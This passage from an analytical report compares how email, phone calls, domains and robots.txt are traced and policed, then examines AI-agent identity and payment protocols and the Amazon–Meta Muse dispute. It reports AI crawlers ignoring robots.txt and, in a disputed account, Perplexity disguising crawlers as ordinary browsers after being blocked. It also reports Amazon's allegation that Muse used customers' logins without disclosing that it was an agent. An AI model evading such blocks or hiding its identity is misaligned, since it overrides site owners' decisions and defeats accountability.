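Refusing a carrier's calls has worked better than fining callers. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed in that database, a public register with more than 11,000 filings. If the FCC removes a company from the database, carriers must stop accepting its calls. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. The eight providers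 had ignored several trace requests, and other carriers had two days from 13 November to stop accepting their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

The clearest success was against a campaign selling car warranties, which made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026) reports that the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours after the FCC told carriers to act against the traffic. Rupy helped to develop the tracing group and was urging Congress to strengthen enforcement, but it is hard to explain such a large and sudden fall by anything other than the FCC's action. The FCC later fined those responsible almost $300 million and had to refer that debt to the Justice Department too.

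Removal from the register doesn't always end a carrier's right to sign calls. When the FCC threatened more than 2,000 carriers with removal in December 2024, the industry body that governs STIR/SHAKEN found 52 possible matches among its members. By the end of 2025, it had withdrawn signing rights from seven of them (STI-GA, 2026). Some of the others had a second valid entry or had quickly corrected the first. In the same year, 99 carriers lost their signing rights over unpaid fees.

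The evidence from complaints on the overall effect is mixed. The FCC received 29,180 complaints about deceptive caller ID in 2024, down from 53,763 in 2020. But complaints about unwanted sales calls rose from 57,917 in 2023 to 73,028 in 2024.

### Old equipment, foreign callers and borrowed identities

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks. If a call crosses even one older network, it loses its signature, as Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains. The risk of losing the signature grows with every company in the chain, as it does for the records of the brake-pad order. In August 2026, TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share it had recorded.

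Small carriers account for much of the gap. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* cites figures from the telecoms company TNS showing that in 2025, 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. TNS says the finances of upgrading are very different for smaller carriers. The FCC has proposed giving them two years to upgrade or adopt another method. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that certain signers deliberately send calls over old networks, where the signatures are lost, to hide that they signed them.

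About half of traces ended abroad in 2020 and fewer than 10% in 2025, according to TransNexus, but this is weak evidence that foreign callers are a shrinking problem because the figures rely on what carriers say about their own location. The traces also turned up 30 or more new carriers a month. Most had registered as American, and some filings used stolen identities, so fraudsters abroad may just be registering as American companies. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers. That won't help much against companies that register with a false name and an American address.

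Other callers avoid the checks altogether. Rupy describes criminals who hack a business's phone system and call from its real number, or who use SIM boxes, machines that hold many SIM cards and make bulk calls look like ordinary mobile calls. SIM boxes cost more than internet calling, and somebody usually has to keep them in the United States, where the police can seize them. The rules have made these calls more expensive and some of the callers easier for the police to reach, but they haven't stopped them.

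### Domain names and the missing owner

An investigator who traces a fraudulent email to brakes-refunds.example has to find out who owns that name. The owner bought it from a registrar, a company that sells domain names and keeps its customers' contact details. A separate company, the registry, runs the master list of names for each ending, such as .com. The registrar or the registry can suspend a name so that browsers no longer find the site, but the site's files stay on their server and the owner can buy another name.

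Until 2018, anyone could look up a domain owner's name, address and phone number in a public directory called WHOIS, though many entries were false and some owners paid for a service that hid their details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation then made it risky to publish personal information. In May 2018, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, let the registrars it contracts with remove most of this information from public view. The consultancy Interisle estimated in 2021 that the directory no longer identified 86.5% of owners, up from 24% before the change.

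The registrar still has the details, but an investigator now has to ask for them. Outside Europe, whether the registrar discloses them depends largely on its own judgement or a legal order. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires registrars to verify owners' details and answer lawful, justified requests within 72 hours. An owner who registered with a stolen identity can avoid being identified either way.

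In April 2024, ICANN gave registrars and registries a stronger duty to act against abuse of domain names. If they have good evidence that somebody is using a name for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), malicious software or certain related attacks, they must promptly stop or disrupt it. The duty doesn't cover other abuses, such as selling counterfeit brake pads. Over the first six months, ICANN opened 192 cases, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 names and the disabling of more than 350 phishing sites. In July 2024, it formally warned the registry for .top that it could lose its contract because it had failed to deal properly with reports of phishing.

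Security companies report hundreds of thousands of phishing domains a year, so 2,700 is a small number. But registrars also suspend names without ICANN's involvement, and the case totals don't show how many more they suspended because of the new duty. A 2024 ICANN-funded study by KOR Labs suggests that checks before a sale may matter more. Registrars with strict registration requirements had 63% fewer malicious registrations, while those that let customers open accounts or buy names automatically had about five times as many. The study measured associations, and criminals may choose lax registrars for other reasons too, but cheap automated registration does make it easier for them to get hundreds of names quickly.

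### A rule that nobody has to follow

Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists which bots should stay away from which pages. A compliant bot reads the file first and looks for its own name, but nothing verifies that name or stops a bot from skipping the file. The 2022 standard for robots.txt states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

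Search engines mostly obeyed robots.txt, partly because websites wanted the traffic they sent and could block them if they misbehaved. Many AI crawlers, which collect pages to train models or answer questions, have less reason to comply. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, found that the share of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from publishers' worries about crawlers, but independent research also found poor compliance. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025) reports an experiment in which Duke University researchers changed the file on their institution's websites. Bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and some, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all.

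A bot can also change its name. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt files banned all bots, then asked Perplexity's search service about them. The service described their contents. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, others visited that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this account. Cloudflare removed the company from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic, which a robots.txt file cannot do.

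Robots.txt may not cover agents, even when their makers respect it. According to Google's documentation, tools that fetch a page at a user's request generally ignore the file because a person made the request. By that reasoning, a shop couldn't use robots.txt to block a customer's shopping agent.

### Who pays, who can refuse and who must answer

| | Email | US phone calls | Domain names | robots.txt |
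|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Senders set up their domains; mail companies run the checks | Carriers | Domain owners, through registration fees | Websites, for bandwidth and blocking tools |
| Who can refuse | Any receiving mail company | Carriers, which must refuse unlisted companies | Registrars and registries | A website that recognises the bot |
| Must anyone help to trace? | Usually only under a legal order | Yes, within 24 hours | In the EU, registrars must answer lawful requests; elsewhere it varies | No |
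| Where the trail leads | A domain | The originating carrier and its customer | The registrar's customer record | A name the bot chose, or a network address |

Email and phone calls improved most when senders and callers had to meet a condition before they could reach people. A shop that sends 50,000 newsletters risks losing every Gmail customer if it doesn't set up DMARC, so it pays someone to do it. Carriers pay for STIR/SHAKEN through fees that ranged from $450 to $97,500 for 2026, according to STI-GA. With robots.txt, by contrast, the website bears the cost when a bot's owner gets its pages.

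Google and Yahoo could refuse mail from bulk senders without a new law because they had so many users that few of those senders could do without them. That makes them gatekeepers on a network anyone can join, and an honest sender whose mail they reject has little choice but to meet their requirements. Phone companies generally have to connect one another's calls, so none of them could have refused a carrier alone. The FCC had to tell thousands of them to refuse the same carrier at the same time.

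Compulsory tracing made the biggest difference to the fourth premise. Email authentication has improved since 2023, but to trace a message, an investigator still has to serve legal orders on one company after another. Phone calls have weaker signatures than email but can be traced much faster, because a carrier that doesn't answer a trace request can lose its connection to the network.

### How agents differ from messages and calls

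An email or phone call usually has to persuade a person before it does harm, and that person can delete it or hang up. An agent's request may move money or erase a file as soon as another system accepts it. An email provider can put a suspicious message in a spam folder and let the recipient decide later, but a payment firm has to check a request before it pays.

Spam filters and call analysts also rely on volume. They detect a sender when thousands of people complain or five billion calls use the same script. An agent that orders one unwanted €1,900 sofa produces a single, ordinary-looking order, which a complaint limit of 0.3% would never catch.

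Tracing an agent's task would also be harder than tracing a phone call. A call passes through a series of carriers, and each has a business reason to record which company handed it over. An agent's task can branch, and each agent may reword it before passing it on. In the brake-pad purchase, the parts catalogue received a search and the payment firm received a charge, so no single message reached both. Asking each company who sent the request would identify the participants, but it wouldn't show which of them dropped the word "genuine".

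The signature on a call shows only whether the customer has the right to use that number. A shop that receives an agent's order would also need a delegation record to know what the user allowed the agent to buy.

The largest difference between telephone networks and agent protocols may be administrative. The FCC can order every American carrier to stop dealing with a company because the law makes carriers register and the FCC knows who they are. Anyone can run an agent over MCP or A2A without registering. To copy the 24-hour tracing rule, a government would first have to decide which companies count as carriers for agents, and whether individuals running agents on their own computers count too.

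## Open protocols that require agents to identify themselves

Without a public register of agents, a shop has to decide for itself which agents to let in. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely, but Meta declined (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

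According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon said that Meta's agent, Muse, entered its store, captured customers' login details and shopped for them without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Customers who send Muse to Amazon now get a pop-up message that the agent is not authorised. A spokesman said such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

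At Muse's launch, Meta said that the agent runs on a secure virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and that users' login details are kept in a separate store so the AI never receives them. TechSpot considers Meta's and Amazon's accounts partly contradictory, but both could be true, because Meta can hold a customer's Amazon password, which is what Amazon objects to, without passing it to the model.

Neither company can verify everything the other says. Amazon can see which customer's account Muse used, the network address and the clicks, but it can't see Meta's password store. Meta can inspect the store, but its users have to trust what Meta says is in it. The complaint about disclosure is easier to test, because anyone can set up a website, send Muse to it and check how Muse identifies itself.

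Amazon must have recognised at least some of Muse's visits, because it showed the pop-up. It also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Advertising brought in $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and agents have little use for advertisements. Amazon is working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. It could have blocked Muse more easily if Muse had identified itself, so agents' makers need some reason to identify their products to shops that may refuse them.

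### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October, Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for businesses, announced an open standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Shopify, Stripe, Walmart, Genesys, Instinct and Rocket were partners. Sierra published a draft three days later and version 1.0 on 13 November. In *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, Lane (2026) counts four drafts in a month before version 1.0.

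At present a company can either block an agent or let it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer can. The Personal Agent Protocol site offers choices in between. Suppose a man asks his agent to return a jacket:

1. The agent fetches a file called poppy.json from a fixed address on the shop's website. The file gives the shop's name, its sign-in service and the ways an agent can connect, such as web pages, an MCP server or the shop's own agent.
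2. The agent checks that the sign-in service really belongs to the shop's domain.
3. It starts a session as a guest and asks about the returns policy.
4. To let it see his order, the man signs in on the shop's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The agent doesn't need his password.
5. The agent attaches a short-lived token to its later requests. Its access lasts until the man or the shop revokes it.

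The October draft of the Personal Agent Protocol had only two kinds of permission, one to read and one to make changes. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) explains that version 1.0 lets a company define its own permissions, such as one for seeing orders and another for returning goods, and mark those that allow irreversible changes.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes the identity checks in a set of developer tools for the protocol's first draft. The agent has its own keys and must prove with every request that it holds the right key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Each company also receives a different identifier for the same user, which stops companies from matching their records on that user. But an investigator tracing the user's agent from one company to another would probably need help from the agent's provider.

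A company can also choose to let agents sign in with a customer's email address and password. Amazon accused Muse of doing something similar without its permission.

Poppy 1.0 is enabled for all Muse users, and Muse now looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits. Shopify publishes the file automatically for all its merchants, and more than 100 companies are design partners. The protocol is less established than these figures suggest. On 17 November, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and the online banking company Mercury and found that all four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. Sierra listed the lender Synchrony among the companies using the protocol, but *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) describes Synchrony's work as a test. Mercury's customers can already have an agent request a transfer, subject to the approval rules on their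 account.

OpenAI, Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare joined Poppy, the Personal Agent Protocol, on 9 October. As of 11 October, Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not in the partner announcements, according to the independent tracker poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). Poppy can't settle the dispute over Muse unless Amazon joins.

### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth adds an identity to an ordinary web request. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If a company at helper.example runs an agent that visits brakes.example, the process is:

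1. The company creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on helper.example.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text with the name of the site it is visiting, the place to find the public key, the time and an expiry time.
3. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the signature along with the request.
4. The shop, or a security company that protects its site, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The shop then applies whatever rules it has for helper.example.

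A thief who copies the signature can't use it at another shop, because it covers the name brakes.example. The thief might be able to reuse it at brakes.example until it expires, unless the software includes a one-time number and the shop checks for repeats. The signature doesn't have to cover the contents of an order, so it may not prove whether the agent asked for one set of brake pads or twelve. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a separate draft, ties the signing key to an access token, which could connect each request to a permission.

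OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent this way, and Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai check signatures for the websites they protect. Amazon's cloud business offers Web Bot Auth to developers who rent its browser for their agents, even though Amazon's online store turns many agents away.

### Signed purchases and approved agents

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with 60 other organisations, partly so that an agent could finish a purchase while its user was away, as VentureBeat reported. AP2 extends A2A and MCP. Its launch version records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present, the shop signs a list of the goods and the price, and she approves it with a key on her device. If she will be away, she signs her conditions for the purchase in advance. Another mandate shows the payment companies that an agent took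 part and whether the user was present.

The woman whose agent ordered a €1,900 sofa would have a much better case under AP2. The shop would need a mandate she had signed, either approving that order or setting earlier conditions that allowed it. Without one, it could hardly claim that she had agreed. The mandates would help her less if she had signed for "a comfortable sofa under €2,000" and the sofa was uncomfortable.

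Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Visa approves an agent and makes its public key available to shops. The agent's signature shows the shop that Visa has approved it and whether it is there to browse or pay. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. The protocol doesn't give the shop a user-signed list of goods. Visa's wider system for agent payments records the user's instructions, such as a spending limit, so an investigator would have to ask Visa or the agent's provider for them.

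Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay had joined Visa's protocol by June, when Visa connected it to ChatGPT so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. That is roughly the number of places that accept Visa cards, and many of them may never check an agent's signature. The merchant count is therefore a poor measure of the protocol's use, as is AP2's list of backers for AP2.

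| Scheme | What it proves | What it leaves open | Who issues and revokes credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poppy | Which agent is connecting and which customer account gave it access | What the user told the agent; whether he approved a particular purchase, since signed approvals are still planned | The agent's maker creates its keys; the company grants access, which it or the user can revoke |
| Web Bot Auth | Which domain's owner signed the request | The user, the permission and the copy of the agent that acted | The operator creates and withdraws its own keys |
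| AP2 | That someone with the user's key approved an order or a set of conditions | Whether the goods were what she wanted; whether somebody tricked her into signing | Usually the company behind her wallet or payment account |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That an agent approved by Visa signed the request | Whether the agent followed its user's instructions | Visa |

### Who controls the standards

In July 2026, the Linux Foundation announced the launch of the x402 Foundation, a 40-member industry body that governs a standard for agent payments. Its leading members include Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe and Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that created x402. None is a consumer group or a public authority. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) noted in August that the US government had issued no rules of its own.

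An x402 payment needs no account or card. If an agent requests an article that costs two cents, the website replies with the price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer of digital dollars, an intermediary confirms it on a blockchain, and the article arrives within seconds. Coinbase reported more than 160 million agent payments in June on Base, its own network. The payment proves that the money came from somebody's wallet, but not whose agent used the wallet. So an industry body can govern a payment standard without requiring agents to identify the people behind them.

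AI companies are also cooperating on other protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts MCP and A2A, announced four more projects in October, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rivals were working together because they considered communication between agents essential. Better communication would reduce the number of incompatible systems an investigator has to deal with, but agents can communicate without leaving a record of who authorised them.

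Sierra and Meta lead the work on Poppy. Its licence lets anyone use and adapt the text but doesn't give them a vote on the next version. Both companies have a commercial interest in the protocol, since Meta runs a personal agent and Sierra sells businesses the agents that it may talk to. Sierra also lists its co-founder Bret Taylor as a board member of OpenAI, one of Poppy's design partners. These connections may help the protocol spread, but they give businesses and smaller agent makers good reason to ask who can change it.

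### When an issuer becomes a gatekeeper

A company that issues credentials becomes a gatekeeper when an agent it rejects can no longer reach shops that would otherwise serve it. Visa, for example, would decide which agents can shop if nearly all shops required its approval, but not if only one in twenty did, because a rejected agent could still use the other nineteen.

No single company issues Web Bot Auth's keys, but power can still concentrate in the companies that check them. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of websites and keeps its own list of bots and agents that it recognises. A shop that accepts Cloudflare's standard settings may never make its own decision about a new agent. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects something similar with Poppy, because most customers will accept the recommended permissions and whoever sets the defaults will in effect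 set the standard. He also warns that a company that sees sessions at many businesses can learn patterns of demand that none of those businesses can see alone.

Shops can face gatekeepers too. Under OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), any agent can use a participating shop's checkout unless the shop refuses that agent or transaction. But a shop has to apply to OpenAI to appear in ChatGPT.

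Neely suggests that businesses ask whether an uncertified agent, or one that uses another payment system, can still reach them. Regulators could ask the same question and require an issuer to publish its conditions, explain each refusal and allow appeals to an independent reviewer. These safeguards matter most when the issuer sells its own agent and so gains from rejecting others.

### Identity and reputation that an agent can carry

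In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, a commentary for the online Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, McGill University law student Chaffer argues for taking this power away from individual platforms. Chaffer agrees with Amazon that agents must identify themselves but disagrees about where the identity should come from. An agent whose standing depends on one company's registry can act only as long as that company allows it, whereas an agent whose identity follows a shared protocol can take it from one service to the next. The user's delegation would then determine whom an agent represents, while each platform would still decide where it may act.

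Chaffer calls for "Know Your Agent" standards, modelled loosely on banks' identity checks on customers. They would include a verifiable identity for the agent, a link to the person or organisation that authorised it, the limits of its authority, and a record of its behaviour. Web Bot Auth provides part of the agent's identity, and Poppy and AP2 cover much of the link to the user and the limits. None of them gives a shop a record of how the agent has behaved elsewhere.

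A shared record would let a shop see that an agent had made 10,000 purchases with three disputes, and would let an investigator find other victims quickly. But somebody would have to decide which complaints count, or a seller could damage the reputation of a competitor's agent with false ones. An operator with a bad record could also start again under a new name, as email fraudsters do with domains. People would also have to apply the rules for corrections and appeals, even if no company owned the record.

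Chaffer uses Bitcoin as an example of a protocol that contains its own rules, since its software checks who owns a coin and whether a transfer is valid. Bitcoin can reject a payment with a bad signature, but it can't refund someone who paid for counterfeit brake pads. Portable identities would make agents easier to trace across many shops, but a court or a payment company would still have to settle most disputes.

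An agent with perfect credentials is of little use if every shop refuses it. Chaffer recognises this and wants open standards to guarantee agents fair access, balanced against platforms' security concerns. The commentary doesn't specify when a platform may refuse an agent.

### A conditional right to send an agent

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that an account holder should have the right to have a software agent do what she may already do by hand. The agent acts as her representative and can't exceed her own permissions, and she can revoke the delegation at any time. The right doesn't cover mass copying of data, bypassing security checks or ignoring limits on the number of requests.

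Their economic model has three parties: a user, an agent's maker and a platform. Each first invests in making the agent work on that platform, for example by adapting the software or improving fraud checks. These investments are worth little elsewhere, and no contract can specify them fully in advance. The parties then bargain over the value they created. The model also assumes that an agent can harm people outside the bargain, for instance by exposing their private messages.

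Zhang and Xu divide the value by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds by joining, taken over all six orders in which the three parties could join one at a time. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the rule affects investment.

Suppose an agent creates £54 million of value on a platform, and its maker could spend £10 million on improvements that would raise this to £81 million. If the platform can block the agent, there is no value until all three parties have joined, so each gets a third. The improvements would raise the maker's share from £18 million to £27 million. That £9 million gain is less than the improvements cost, so the maker doesn't invest.

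Now suppose the user has a right to send the agent, and she and the maker can create two-thirds of the value without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds the remaining third only when it joins last, in two of the six orders, so it gets a ninth of the total. The user and the maker get four-ninths each. The improvements would raise the maker's share from £24 million to £36 million, a £12 million gain that is worth the cost.

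The maker still has no reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose the agent causes £8 million of such harm, which £3 million of safety work would prevent. To address this, Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, under which a platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets checkable requirements on security, permission, records and use of data. The platform can still refuse an agent that fails them. The table assumes that a platform with full control would prevent the harm at no cost.

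| | Platform can refuse any agent | User may send any agent | Platform must accept certified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the maker invest in improvements? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maker's share after its costs | £18m | £26m | £23m |
| Harm to others | None | £8m | None |
| Total value after costs and harm | £54m | £63m | £68m |

Certification is the best option here, but other numbers would change the ranking. If the harm were only £1 million, letting users send any agent would be worth £70 million in total. Zhang and Xu likewise find that the best rule depends on the setting, and that platform control is more attractive where an agent could expose many other people's private information. In their simulations, certification reduces losses, but they chose the values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real dispute.

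The result depends on requirements that somebody can verify. Amazon could count Muse's requests and test whether a customer's revocation works, but it couldn't see how Meta stores passwords. An independent examiner would have to inspect Meta's systems for that. If Amazon did the certifying itself, it could use strict or vague conditions to recover much of its power to exclude competitors.

Certified delegation would help overseers because agent makers would have to keep good records to get access. Today, Amazon can refuse Meta's agent Muse no matter how carefully Meta documents the agent's actions. If a shop promised to admit certified agents, Meta would have a reason to pay for an audit.

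### Small developers, anonymous users and agents that don't enrol

A signing key costs almost nothing, but an audit can be expensive. A £50,000 audit costs 5p per user for an agent with a million users and £50 per user for one with a thousand. In the example above, if certification cost more than £8 million, the maker would be better off without the certificate or the improvements, and the platform would regain control. Lighter requirements for agents that can only read information, or fees that rise with a company's size, would help small developers. Volunteers who publish free agents might still have nobody to pay for the audit or take responsibility for each copy.

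The schemes also differ in how much anonymity they give users. A Web Bot Auth signature from a large provider doesn't reveal which of its users sent a request. But if someone runs an agent at home and signs its requests under her own domain, every site it visits can recognise her. She could avoid this by using a trusted intermediary like the one Chan and colleagues propose. Payments through x402 don't require a name, but the blockchain keeps a public record of a wallet's purchases, and a single delivery to a home address could link them all to a person.

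Agents that never enrol are the hardest problem. Gmail can require every bulk sender to authenticate its mail, but an online shop's human customers don't sign their requests, so an unsigned agent can pass as one of them. If the shop required everyone to prove their identity, it would lose customers and end anonymous browsing on its site, even for people who don't use agents.

Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* describes how the company asks agents to identify themselves and sets their level of access accordingly. An honest agent has good reason to identify itself because it may get faster searches and fewer failed orders, but a fraudster who only needs to place one order with a stolen card gains much less from doing so.

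Shops can also guard against the most harmful actions without knowing which customers are agents. A furniture shop could require a customer to confirm on her phone any order above €500, whether she or her agent placed it. This check would have stopped the unwanted sofa order even if the agent had never identified itself, as long as the agent couldn't read and answer messages on her phone.
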